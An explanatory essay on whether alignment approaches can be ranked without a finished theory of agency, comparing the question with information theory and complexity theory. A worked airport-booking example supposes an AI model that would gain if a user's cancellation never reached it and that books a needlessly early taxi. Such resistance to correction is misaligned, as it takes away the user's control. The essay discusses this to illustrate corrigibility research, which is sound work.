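# Must a mathematical theory of agency be complete before alignment approaches can be ranked by promise?

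## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend or value. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, from training a system on people's ratings of its answers to inspecting the computations inside it, and they disagree about which deserve the most work. *Types and degrees of alignment*, a taxonomy of the ways an AI might serve people, describes the promise of these proposals as "heavily disputed".

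One response to the dispute is that nobody can say which approaches to alignment are most promising until there is a mathematical theory of agency as finished as information theory or computational complexity theory. Engineers who design ways of sending data can compare their designs against the limits in information theory, the mathematics of communication. People who design algorithms can consult complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Nobody has a comparable theory of agents, meaning systems that model their surroundings and choose actions that serve their goals, and the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most would be agents.

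This claim has three versions that are easy to confuse. In the strong version, no ranking of approaches is justified until the theory is complete. In the middle version, rankings are unreliable until the theory reaches some threshold short of completeness, and anyone who defends this version needs to say where that threshold is. In the weak version, mathematical work on agency should have priority for people's time now, regardless of what can be said about the other approaches.

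The three forms take very different amounts of evidence to refute. A single pair of approaches that somebody can order for good reasons would refute the strong form, but not the middle form, which allows for an occasional lucky or easy comparison. The weak form could be true even if ranking were easy. It is itself a ranking, since it puts one line of work ahead of the others, so it conflicts with the strong form. If no ranking is justified yet, then "theory is the most promising thing to work on" isn't justified either. Someone who holds both forms can avoid this conflict by treating the theory as a precondition for comparing approaches rather than as one of the approaches, but they still need some reason to think that people can meet the precondition.

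The reasonable reading of "complete" is a settled framework, one whose definitions and central limits are fixed even though questions within it remain open. It can't sensibly mean that no questions remain, because information theory and complexity theory still have open questions. "Ranking by promise" means ordering approaches by how likely further work on each is to lead to alignment. Such a ranking is a forecast about research, which can be useful even if it is uncertain and doesn't compare every pair of approaches.

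### An agent with a flight to catch

Suppose a traveller asks a software assistant to get her to the airport, and the assistant can book a train or a taxi. In its model of its surroundings, the train arrives in time on 80% of days and the taxi on 95%. The assistant also has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Catching the flight by train scores 100 and missing it scores 0. The taxi costs more, so taking it lowers both scores by 10, to 90 and −10.

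The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The train's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and the taxi's is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−10) = 85, so the assistant books the taxi. If trains start arriving in time on 90% of days, the train's expected utility rises to 90 and the assistant switches. Researchers use "agent" to mean, roughly, a system like this one, whose choices respond to what it believes and what it wants.

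Their own definitions require more than this. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician by training, runs one of the main research programmes in the area. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans toward particular goals. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Will Petillo that she means the word to cover humans and potential aliens as well as machines. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that an agent does "something like" maximizing a utility function, and has something like a world model and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Replacing these hedges with definitions is a large part of the research.

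On one of the railway's bad days, the assistant could order the taxi for four in the morning, which might raise the chance of catching an afternoon flight from 95% to 99% and the taxi's score from 85 to 89. The assistant's arithmetic would be right, but it would be misaligned because its utility function doesn't count the traveller's sleep or the day she would spend in a departure lounge. Kosoy is concerned about the same fault in a far more capable system, one that makes long-term plans toward goals people don't share, with catastrophic results. That is why her theory is about agents in particular, even though many AI systems are not agents.

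Agent foundations is the research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they can behave. Its researchers would ignore details such as the train timetable and ask what holds for any system like the booking assistant. They would ask whether an assistant that succeeds in a wide range of cities must contain a model of the city it is in, whether an observer who sees only the bookings could work out the utility function behind them, and what the assistant should do when it lacks the computing time to compare every route. Altair lists the general version of the first question among the things he would like to prove.

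Altair hopes for a formulation of agency that would let people answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely. He compares it to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies what any step-by-step procedure can compute and so let people understand the potential and limits of computers. He sees proofs as a way to understand how systems behave, and is not aiming for an AI with a proof of safety attached. So even the mathematics he hopes for would not automatically certify one approach and rule out the rest.

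### The approaches to be ranked

Five approaches come up again and again.

Value learning means building an AI that infers what people value from what they do and say, and then acts on what it has inferred. The airport assistant might notice from past bookings that the traveller pays extra to sleep late.

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, including being switched off. The example shows why this may not be a trivial requirement. Suppose the traveller's child falls ill and she cancels the trip. The assistant's utility function still scores staying at home as a missed flight, worth 0, and the taxi as 85, so the assistant does better by that measure if the cancellation never reaches it. Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, writes in *We are confused about agency* that corrigibility looks difficult and perhaps even confusing from the standpoint of decision theory (the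 mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), but essential in practice.

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained system represents and aims at by reading its internal computations.

Training on human feedback uses people's judgements of a system's behaviour to improve the system. Jan Leike and colleagues describe a general version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), with the goal of creating agents that behave as the user intends. First, a model learns a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, from the user's feedback. Then the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that score well.

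Delegating alignment research to AI means having AI systems do much of the work of aligning later and more capable ones.

The list is slightly awkward to rank because its items are not all rivals. In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy names value learning and delegation as two examples of a strategy for solving the technical problem. She describes the more safety-conscious AI companies as presenting a step-by-step plan in which interpretability tools and empirical tests check whether some other method has worked. Corrigibility is a property that one might try to produce by training on human feedback, so ranking the two against each other would compare a goal with one possible way of reaching it.

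A ranking also depends on how specifically each approach is described. Kosoy points out that value learning is only a general direction, and that her own proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, is much more specific but still not specific enough to implement. A verdict on value learning as a whole could be wrong about her version of it. No theorem about agents would solve this part of the problem, because whoever makes the ranking has to say which approaches it includes and at what level of detail. Some of the disagreement about promise may come from people not having done so.

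### Where the claim comes from

The research programme behind the claim developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was at first almost entirely the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kosoy, whose work MIRI has supported, told Petillo that Yudkowsky started talking about the dangers of AI in 2000, and that the institute then spent most of its time looking for a foundational mathematical theory that would help with alignment. This work began before the deep learning revolution, when there were no capable AI systems to experiment on. MIRI has since moved toward policy and public outreach.

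In the 2010s the institute set out its programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Its longest section covered "highly reliable agent designs", which included realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't had time to work out) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself). Shorter sections covered designs that tolerate errors and value learning.

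MIRI's case for all this was more modest than the claim at issue here. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that MIRI expected to be better able to design safe systems if it understood the solutions to these problems, whether smarter-than-human machines were ten years away or a hundred. MIRI looked for problems that few other people were studying, and for tools that would help with aligned systems in particular and not just with intelligent systems in general. It left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, mainly because an active community already worked on it, although MIRI thought it crucial for very reliable programs. These choices did not rank alignment approaches by promise, but they show that the people who founded the field set research priorities, and gave reasons for them, without a finished theory.

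The more sweeping version is a catchphrase, "we are confused about agency". Wyeth calls it a signal of membership in the research culture around MIRI, and says people usually offer it as an argument for delaying AI development until researchers have done certain mathematics, particularly in learning theory and decision theory. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that "confused" is simply the wrong description of what researchers know, and would rather they named the particular things they don't understand, such as what it would take for one system to accept correction from another.

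A commenter replied that Wyeth had misread the slogan. The commenter took it to mean that the existing framework, expected utility maximization, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found. This is a narrower complaint than saying there is no framework at all, and it leaves more room for judging approaches before a better framework is found.

Wyeth also observes that nearly every established agenda in agent foundations focuses on one confusion that seems relevant to safety. He names Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel as exceptions because they attack the whole problem more or less directly. If he is right, most of the field isn't trying to build the complete theory that the strong form requires.

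### Who defends which form

Kosoy defends the middle form or something close to it. Her favoured plan is to develop the theory until researchers can propose adequate alignment methods "with high confidence", and then to test those methods at little risk. Her threshold applies to proposing methods, not to comparing them. She also accepts the weak form, since she told Petillo that theoretical foundations are the most important use of whatever time is available. She can't hold the strong form, because in *AI alignment metastrategy* she compares her plan with three others, including an indefinite halt to transformative AI and the augmentation of human intelligence, and calls her own the favourite while admitting that the theory has a long way to go.

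In Wyeth's rough summary, John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, argues that people lack even the right concepts for talking about agency. This supports the middle form of the claim, since bad concepts would make rankings unreliable, but it is far from establishing the strong form.

Altair mildly defends the weak form. In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, he calls agent foundations the type of research people have to do to get a good future, but also just one of a very large number of jobs that AI safety needs done. He is milder still in his earlier research agenda, where he judges that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining him, and says he stays with theory because he is better at it.

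Milder arguments for theory have spread well beyond MIRI's circle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes learning theory in its alignment research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes understanding the factors that shape what a system learns as "a major boon" to alignment, because a model can do well on its training objective and then act unsafely in a different setting. This is a weaker claim than calling that understanding a prerequisite, or even a priority.

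No identifiable author has argued for the strong form. The closest published argument is the one Wyeth attributes to the catchphrase, but it concerns delaying AI, not whether approaches can be ranked in the meantime. Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda and might seem likely to hold the strong form, has judged approaches without waiting for a complete theory. In *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?*, he sorts alignment approaches by where their confidence in a system would come from, such as understanding its thinking or having watched it succeed at many similar tasks. He calls the ones that rely heavily on evaluating its outputs "doomed".

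## What information theory settled and how it lets engineers compare codes

Information theory is an attractive model for a theory of agency because its central limits arrived in a single paper. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon of Bell Labs defined how much information a source produces and how much a channel, such as a telephone line, radio band or disk, can carry. He also proved a limit on every possible way of connecting the two. Anyone with a new transmission method could then work out how far it fell short of the best possible method without knowing what that method was.

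Shannon reached his results partly by setting aside what messages mean, which he considered irrelevant to the engineering problem. He treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. A system had to handle any of them, because its designer couldn't know which one people would send. This let him describe messages by their probabilities, which he could analyze mathematically.

### Entropy and the limit on compression

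Suppose a source produces symbols independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its entropy, in bits per symbol, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that changed smoothly with the probabilities, grew with the number of equally likely options, and gave consistent answers when a choice is split into two successive ones. He proved that only the entropy formula has all three properties, apart from the choice of unit. But he considered that proof relatively unimportant, and wrote that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications.

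One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two binary digits per letter would be enough to encode it, but its entropy is only 1.75 bits per letter, and a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses exactly that many digits on average. The receiver can always tell where one letter ends, because no letter's code is the beginning of another's.

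The source coding theorem extends this to other sources. By encoding long enough messages, engineers can get as close as they like to H binary digits per symbol, but they can't use fewer than H without losing information. This is because a long message is almost always typical, meaning that each symbol's frequency is close to its probability. There are only about 2^(HN) typical messages of N symbols, so about HN binary digits are enough to number them all.

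### Capacity and the 11% channel

On a noisy channel, the rate at which information gets through is the rate at which it is sent minus the uncertainty about the message that remains after the signal arrives. Shannon imagined a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets 1% of them wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits per second, so 919 get through. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a channel that gets half its digits wrong, though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The remaining uncertainty on that channel is the full 1,000 bits per second, so no information gets through.

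The capacity of a channel is the largest value this difference can take:

C = max [H(x) − H(x|y)].

Here x is the channel's input, y is its output, H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains once y is known, and the maximum is over all possible input sources.

Capacity matters because, by the noisy-channel theorem, codes can make errors as rare as anyone wants at any rate below it, but at no rate above it. Shannon admitted this was surprising, since one would expect ever rarer errors to require ever more repetition, until the rate of transmission fell to nothing.

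Take a channel that flips each binary digit with probability 11%. Its capacity is

C = 1 − [0.11 log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 log₂(1/0.89)] ≈ 1 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.50

bits per use. The obvious defence against the noise is to send every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. The vote goes wrong when the channel flips two or three of the copies, which has probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%. The rate is 1/3, since each bit takes three uses of the channel. Five copies cut the errors to 1.1% at a rate of 1/5, and seven copies cut them to 0.4% at a rate of 1/7. Repetition really does behave in the way that made the theorem surprising.

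But by the theorem, some codes with rates just under 1/2 make errors as rare as desired, so they are both faster and far more reliable than threefold repetition. Threefold repetition takes three million uses of the channel to send a file of a million bits and leaves about 34,000 bits wrong. A good enough code with a rate of 0.49 would take about 2.04 million uses and almost always deliver the whole file intact.

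### Why random codes reach capacity

Shannon proved that a code picked at random will probably be good, and the 11% channel shows why. His proof doesn't construct a good code.

A sender transmitting blocks of 10,000 digits at a rate of 0.45 conveys 4,500 bits of message per block, so there are 2^4500 possible messages. Each message's codeword is the recorded result of its own 10,000 coin tosses. The sender and the receiver both keep the full list of codewords.

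The channel will flip about 1,100 of the digits in a block, and more than 1,200 in fewer than one block in a thousand. So the receiver looks through the list for a codeword that differs from the received block in at most 1,200 places. The right codeword will almost always qualify, and the only other danger is that a wrong one does too.

Of the 2^10000 possible sequences, about 2^5300 lie within 1,200 flips of the received block. A wrong codeword is a random sequence, so it has a chance of about 2^−4700 of being one of them. There are about 2^4500 wrong codewords, so the expected number that qualify is about 2^−200, which is negligible. Nearly all failures therefore come from unusually noisy blocks, and these become rarer as blocks get longer, because the fraction of flipped digits settles closer to 11%. The receiver can then lower the threshold from 12% toward 11%, and the same calculation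 works for any rate below 1/2.

This calculation gives the average error over all the lists the coin might have produced. If that average is tiny, at least one list must do that well. Shannon pointed out that almost all of them come close to the ideal.

A similar count suggests why no code can beat capacity. Each codeword can plausibly turn into about 2^5000 different received blocks, so the 2^10000 possible blocks have room for only about 2^5000 codewords that the receiver can tell apart. At 0.6 bits per use, any code leaves the receiver with at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty per use.

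### Distance from capacity as a yardstick

Capacity gives engineers a common scale for codes that work on completely different principles. *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by Costello and Forney (2006), describes how engineers use this scale on the channel researchers studied most. In this channel, steady random noise adds to the signal, as in the receiver of a space probe's radio link. Its capacity is W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, where W is the bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

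Engineers can solve this formula for the least power that allows reliable transmission at a given bandwidth and data rate. A real code's gap to capacity is how much more power it needs to reach a target error rate, such as one wrong bit in 100,000. Engineers measure the gap in decibels (dB), and a gap of 3 dB means the code needs about twice the minimum power.

| Method | Date | Gap to capacity | Power needed, relative to the minimum |
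|---|---|---|---|
| No coding | n/a | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA's standard code for deep space | 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, simulated | 2001 | 0.040 dB | 1.01 times |

The last figure is for an error rate of one wrong bit in a million, and the others are for one in 100,000. Each gap compares a method with the limit for that method's own data rate.

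Engineers could have put these methods in the same order by testing them against each other, but the tests wouldn't have shown how much improvement was left. When the NASA code beat its predecessors, for example, engineers needed to know the channel's capacity to see that a perfect code would need a little over half as much power. By 2006, Costello and Forney could say that there was little performance left to gain on channels of this kind.

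Engineers can also use the limit to tell when a code is wrong for a channel. Shannon described a code by his colleague Richard Hamming that adds three extra digits to every four message digits and corrects any single error in the block of seven. On an artificial channel that flips either one digit or none in each block, with all eight possibilities equally likely, the code's rate of 4/7 equals the capacity, so no reliable code could have a higher rate. On the 11% channel, 4/7 is above capacity, so no decoder could make this code reliable. More than one block in six would contain two or more errors, which the code can't correct.

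### From the theorem to usable codes

Although almost every code was good, the random code for the 11% channel would be useless in practice, because nobody could store its 2^4500 codewords, let alone search them for every block. Shannon conceded that following the method of his proof was generally impractical, and that apart from some trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit series of codes that approached the ideal.

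For the first couple of decades, most researchers tried to solve this with algebra. They mainly aimed to maximize a code's minimum distance, the number of places in which its two most similar codewords differ, because a large minimum distance guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. This produced useful codes, including the ones on compact discs, but it turned out not to be the way to reach capacity. Turbo codes, which come close to capacity, have rather poor minimum distances.

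Robert Gallager invented LDPC codes in the early 1960s. An LDPC code is made up of many simple checks, each on a few digits, and the decoder improves its estimate of every digit by passing probabilities back and forth between the digits and the checks. The hardware of the time wasn't powerful enough for this decoding method, and researchers largely forgot about the codes for more than 30 years. At a workshop in 1971, one coding theorist gave a talk that became famous for arguing that coding was dead.

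The breakthrough came in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. The encoder processes the data twice, the second time in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders take turns refining each other's estimates of every bit. According to Costello and Forney, many people in the field assumed the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Researchers then rediscovered LDPC codes and found that these codes could get even closer to capacity if some digits took part in many more checks than others.

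Ranking alignment approaches by promise means forecasting which line of research will succeed. Coding theorists in the 1960s knew the exact limit and could measure any finished code against it. Even with this settled theory, it was hard to judge whether algebraic codes or Gallager's codes were more promising, and most of them backed algebraic codes, which did not reach the limit.

A proof that a family of codes reaches capacity doesn't settle which code to use. David Forney showed in 1966 that two codes combined, one inside the other, could work at any rate up to capacity, with decoding effort that grows only moderately with the code's length. NASA's standard code combined two codes in this way but was still 2.5 dB from the limit.

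Polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan introduced in 2009, have a stronger claim to reaching capacity. In *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), he explains that he first conceived them as a way to raise the cutoff rate, a lower benchmark than capacity, and ended up raising it to capacity. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) cites the proof that they reach capacity on symmetric channels with binary inputs, with low-complexity encoding and decoding. The 11% channel is one of these, so it got a practical construction with a proof about 60 years after Shannon's theorem. But the proof applies as block length grows without limit, so it doesn't give a single gap in decibels to compare with the figures for turbo and LDPC codes. That gap depends on the block length and the decoder.

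### Delay, decoding cost and the choice of a code

The LDPC code that came within 0.040 dB of capacity used blocks of ten million digits, half of them carrying data. On a link that delivers 28,800 bits of data per second, the speed of a good telephone modem in 1994, one block would take nearly three minutes to arrive. That delay might be acceptable for pictures from a distant planet, but not for a conversation. Shannon already knew that getting close to the ideal generally requires a long delay, because the receiver has to collect a large sample of the noise before it can decode the message.

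Codes also differ in how much computation they take to decode. The modem standard of 1994 offered two optional codes that performed better than its basic one. Costello and Forney report that the first saved another 0.3 dB but took four times the decoding work, and the second saved a further 0.15 dB but quadrupled the work again. Whether 0.45 dB is worth 16 times the computation depends on who pays for the power and who pays for the chip. It often is for deep-space missions, where a fraction of a decibel is worth a great deal and the receiver on Earth can be as complex as it needs to be.

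The ranking of codes can even change with the target error rate. Below about one wrong bit in 100,000, the error rate of a typical turbo code stops falling steeply as the signal power increases, because a few of its codewords are too similar. An application that needs far fewer errors than that may do better with a code that performs worse at the usual target. Engineers use capacity in all these decisions, but they have to supply the other inputs themselves.

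### Channels with several users

With several users, even the limit may be unknown. In a broadcast channel, for example, one sender has a different message for each of two receivers. Sending faster to one receiver may mean sending more slowly to the other, so capacity is a region containing all the pairs of rates that are possible together, rather than a single number.

*Second-Order Asymptotics for the Scalar Gaussian Broadcast Channel*, from November 2026, describes this region as unknown in general. Researchers know it for some classes of channel, including those in which one receiver gets a strictly better signal than the other. For the general case, the best known region was one Katalin Marton proposed in 1979, and for nearly 50 years nobody knew whether it was the full answer.

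Marton's region was the leading candidate for the capacity region of the two-receiver broadcast channel, but some channels can carry more than it allows. *Sub-optimality of Marton's Inner Bound for the Two-Receiver Broadcast Channel* (Huang, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves this with a channel for which a code that treats two uses together achieves more than twice what Marton's formula gives for one use. Such exceptions are rare, and the differences are tiny, about one part in a million. Earlier researchers had run similar searches, including tests of a related conjecture on more than 10,000 random channels of each of several sizes, and had found no exception. The new search was guided by AI and used the counterexample to each conjecture to look for a counterexample to the next. The proof does not provide a new candidate for the capacity region.

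The interference channel, in which two senders disturb each other's receivers, is in a similar state. Te Sun Han and Kingo Kobayashi devised the usual approach, in which each sender splits its message into a part that only its own receiver decodes and a part that both receivers decode. *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (2026) extends this split to any number of users and gives a capacity region for its model of a channel with Gaussian noise. *Interference-Free Capacity of a Binary Interference Channel with Causal Observation* (2026) solves a binary case exactly, but only for receivers that can choose between two ways of observing the signal. It treats the general channel as a separate problem.

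In 1948 Shannon defined entropy and capacity and established the limits for one sender and one receiver. He left open how to build codes that approach those limits with a practical amount of computation, which took until the 1990s to work out. He also left open what several users can achieve on a shared channel, and nobody can yet answer that in general. Engineers went ahead without that answer, and by 2006 third-generation mobile networks, in which many phones share the airwaves, had adopted turbo codes.

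## Computational complexity and what "complete" can mean for a theory

Computational complexity theory, the other model for a finished theory of agency, is less complete than information theory. Its most famous question, whether P equals NP, has been open since Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. Computer scientists still rely on the theory because its definitions have held up and it lets them compare problems whose true difficulty nobody knows.

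### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 to make precise what a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding a symbol or a blank, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

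A Turing machine needs only a few rules to add 1 to a binary number. It starts at the last digit and moves left, changing every 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, where it writes a 1 and stops. On 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). With more rules and enough tape and time, a Turing machine can compute anything a modern computer can.

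Many details of Turing's design were arbitrary and don't affect which functions the machine can compute. A machine with one tape can simulate a machine with two by storing both tapes in alternate squares of its own, marking the position of each head, and sweeping back and forth to carry out each step. Similar methods work for extra symbols or a tape that is endless in both directions. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which uses rules for substituting expressions into one another instead of a tape, defines exactly the same functions. This agreement is the main reason people accept the Church–Turing thesis, and Altair hopes to find a counterpart to that thesis for agents.

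The exact number of steps a computation takes is less robust, because it depends partly on the machine. A machine with two tapes can check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome in time proportional to n, by copying the string and reading the copy backwards. A machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends of the string, which takes time proportional to n².

### P and NP

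Complexity theorists avoid most of this trouble by using a coarser measure. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. Imitating several tapes on one tape roughly squares the number of steps at worst, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so P is the same for one-tape and multi-tape machines. Quantum computers may be an exception, because they could factor large numbers in polynomial time and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to do so.

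The distinction is coarse but often useful. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which takes a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years.

The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, but checking any one of them is easy. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a machine that can find the answer in polynomial time can ignore the evidence. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that every problem with easily checked answers also has a fast method for finding them.

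### Turning a formula into a graph

A reduction converts every case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. If the conversion takes polynomial time, a fast method for B also gives a fast method for A. B is therefore at least as hard as A, apart from the time the conversion takes.

For example, 3-SAT reduces to the independent set problem. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a series of clauses, each with three options, at least one of which must be true. The independent set problem is to decide whether a graph contains k dots with no line between any two of them. A host faces this problem when looking for k guests who have never quarrelled with each other.

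Here is a formula with two clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z).

To convert it, we draw a dot for each of the six options and join the three dots within each clause, which makes two triangles. We then join the dots in different triangles that contradict each other, x to "not x" and z to "not z". The graph has eight lines, and the question becomes whether it has an independent set of two dots.

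Two dots in the same triangle always have a line between them, so an independent set of two dots has to take one from each triangle. There are nine such pairs, and lines rule out only two of them. One of the remaining seven is x with "not z", and setting x to true and z to false satisfies both clauses, whatever y is.

It works in the other direction too. Suppose y is true while x and z are false, which makes the formula true. Each clause then contains at least one true option, so we can pick one from each, say y from the first clause and "not x" from the second. No line joins them, because lines between triangles only join contradictory options, which can't both be true.

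For a formula with m clauses, the graph has 3m dots, and the question is whether it has an independent set of m dots. If a formula contains all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, every choice of true and false makes one of them false, so the graph of 24 dots has no independent set of eight. Building the graph takes polynomial time, so a fast method for independent set would also give a fast method for 3-SAT.

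Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. They did this by writing out the workings of the machine that checks the evidence as one long formula. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1972 Richard Karp used chains of reductions to show that 21 problems were NP-complete, and researchers have since added thousands, including independent set. If any one of these problems has a polynomial-time method, they all do.

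This affects what people choose to work on. A programmer who learns that a scheduling problem is NP-complete will usually stop looking for a fast method that always finds the best schedule, and will try approximations or special cases instead. This is sensible even though nobody has proved that the fast method doesn't exist.

### What more time buys

Complexity theorists have proved some limits outright. The time hierarchy theorem shows that machines with enough extra time can solve more problems. For any reasonable function g, if f(n) log f(n) becomes negligible compared with g(n) as the input size n grows, then some problem can be solved in about g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. For instance, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n².

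The proof uses a machine D whose input is a description of another machine M. D simulates M running on that same description for as long as g(n) allows, then gives the opposite answer. Suppose some machine could solve D's problem in only f(n) steps. If that machine's own description is the input, padded to make it long enough, D has time to finish the simulation and gives the opposite answer, so the machine is wrong about that input. The logarithm in the theorem comes from the extra time the simulation takes. Turing had used a similar argument to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

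P is therefore smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies between them, because a machine with exponential time can try every possible piece of evidence. So NP differs from P, from EXP, or from both, but the theorem doesn't show which.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this kind of argument can't settle on its own whether P equals NP. Imitation still works if every machine can consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step, so any conclusion that rests only on imitation must hold for every oracle. But they found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

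### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open as of early December 2026, although AI has solved many other famous problems this year. In August, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson asked in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* whether he would even want a solution if it meant that humans would stop doing mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. They included a major result on unique games, a problem connected with how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this result is not about P versus NP itself.

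One possible way to prove that P and NP differ is through Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. Any polynomial-time program can be turned into circuits with polynomially many gates, so if some problem in NP needed more gates than any polynomial allows, P and NP would differ. Researchers had fallen far short of proving this. For general circuits and comparable problems, they could prove only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the input length n.

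The first improvement on that appeared in an OpenAI paper of November 24 about matrix multiplication. One step of the proof shows that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. OpenAI didn't announce this result. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. It is a breakthrough after half a century, but n(log n)ᵃ grows more slowly than n², and a proof that P differs from NP would need a lower bound that grows faster than every power of n.

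An algebraic relative of P versus NP involves the permanent, a sum of products taken from an n × n grid of numbers. Over the summer an OpenAI model proved that computing the permanent takes at least on the order of n² log log n arithmetic operations, up from the previous bound of n². Aaronson found this the most exciting of a batch of ten results. Two of his readers were unimpressed because the model had used known methods that work just as well on some easily computed polynomials, and so can't separate hard polynomials from easy ones. Aaronson wondered why, if the proof was so routine, nobody had improved such a famous bound for decades.

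### Breaking the n log n barrier

Limits that people believe in but haven't proved are less secure. Around 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as it does with the method children learn at school. Anatoly Karatsuba soon proved him wrong. To multiply 23 by 41, a schoolchild does four small multiplications (2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1). Karatsuba's method needs only three, which are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. As Quanta Magazine explains, people can repeat the trick on smaller and smaller pieces of a long number, replacing multiplications with additions, which take far fewer steps. The total number of steps then grows like n to the power of 1.585.

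In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the time needed to multiply two n-digit integers to the order of n log n log log n, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, proved that it is, for a Turing machine with several tapes. When they announced the method in 2019, CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* noted that it remained to be proved that no faster method exists.

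*Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* describes a proof by Afshani, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen that circuits for multiplication need at least about n log n gates if a certain conjecture about sending data through networks is true.

OpenAI's October release included a method that is faster than n log n, taking about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is a very small positive number. If the method carries over to circuits with no overhead, the network conjecture is false. Others soon began to increase κ. In mid-October, *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) gave a conditional value of about 0.0000413, slightly above the previous record for that version of the construction.

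The release also improved on the n log n bound for the discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a list of n samples, such as points in a sound recording, as a mixture of frequencies. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965. By November, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) had given a computer-checked proof that n(log n)^(1−δ) steps are enough, with δ = 0.0030201659, improving on the previous certified figure by about six billionths.

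For a billion samples, dividing by (log n)^δ reduces the work by about 1%. Even if the new method were otherwise as efficient as the old one, it would halve the work only when the number of samples had more than 10⁹⁹ digits. It is otherwise less efficient, because the new construction is enormous.

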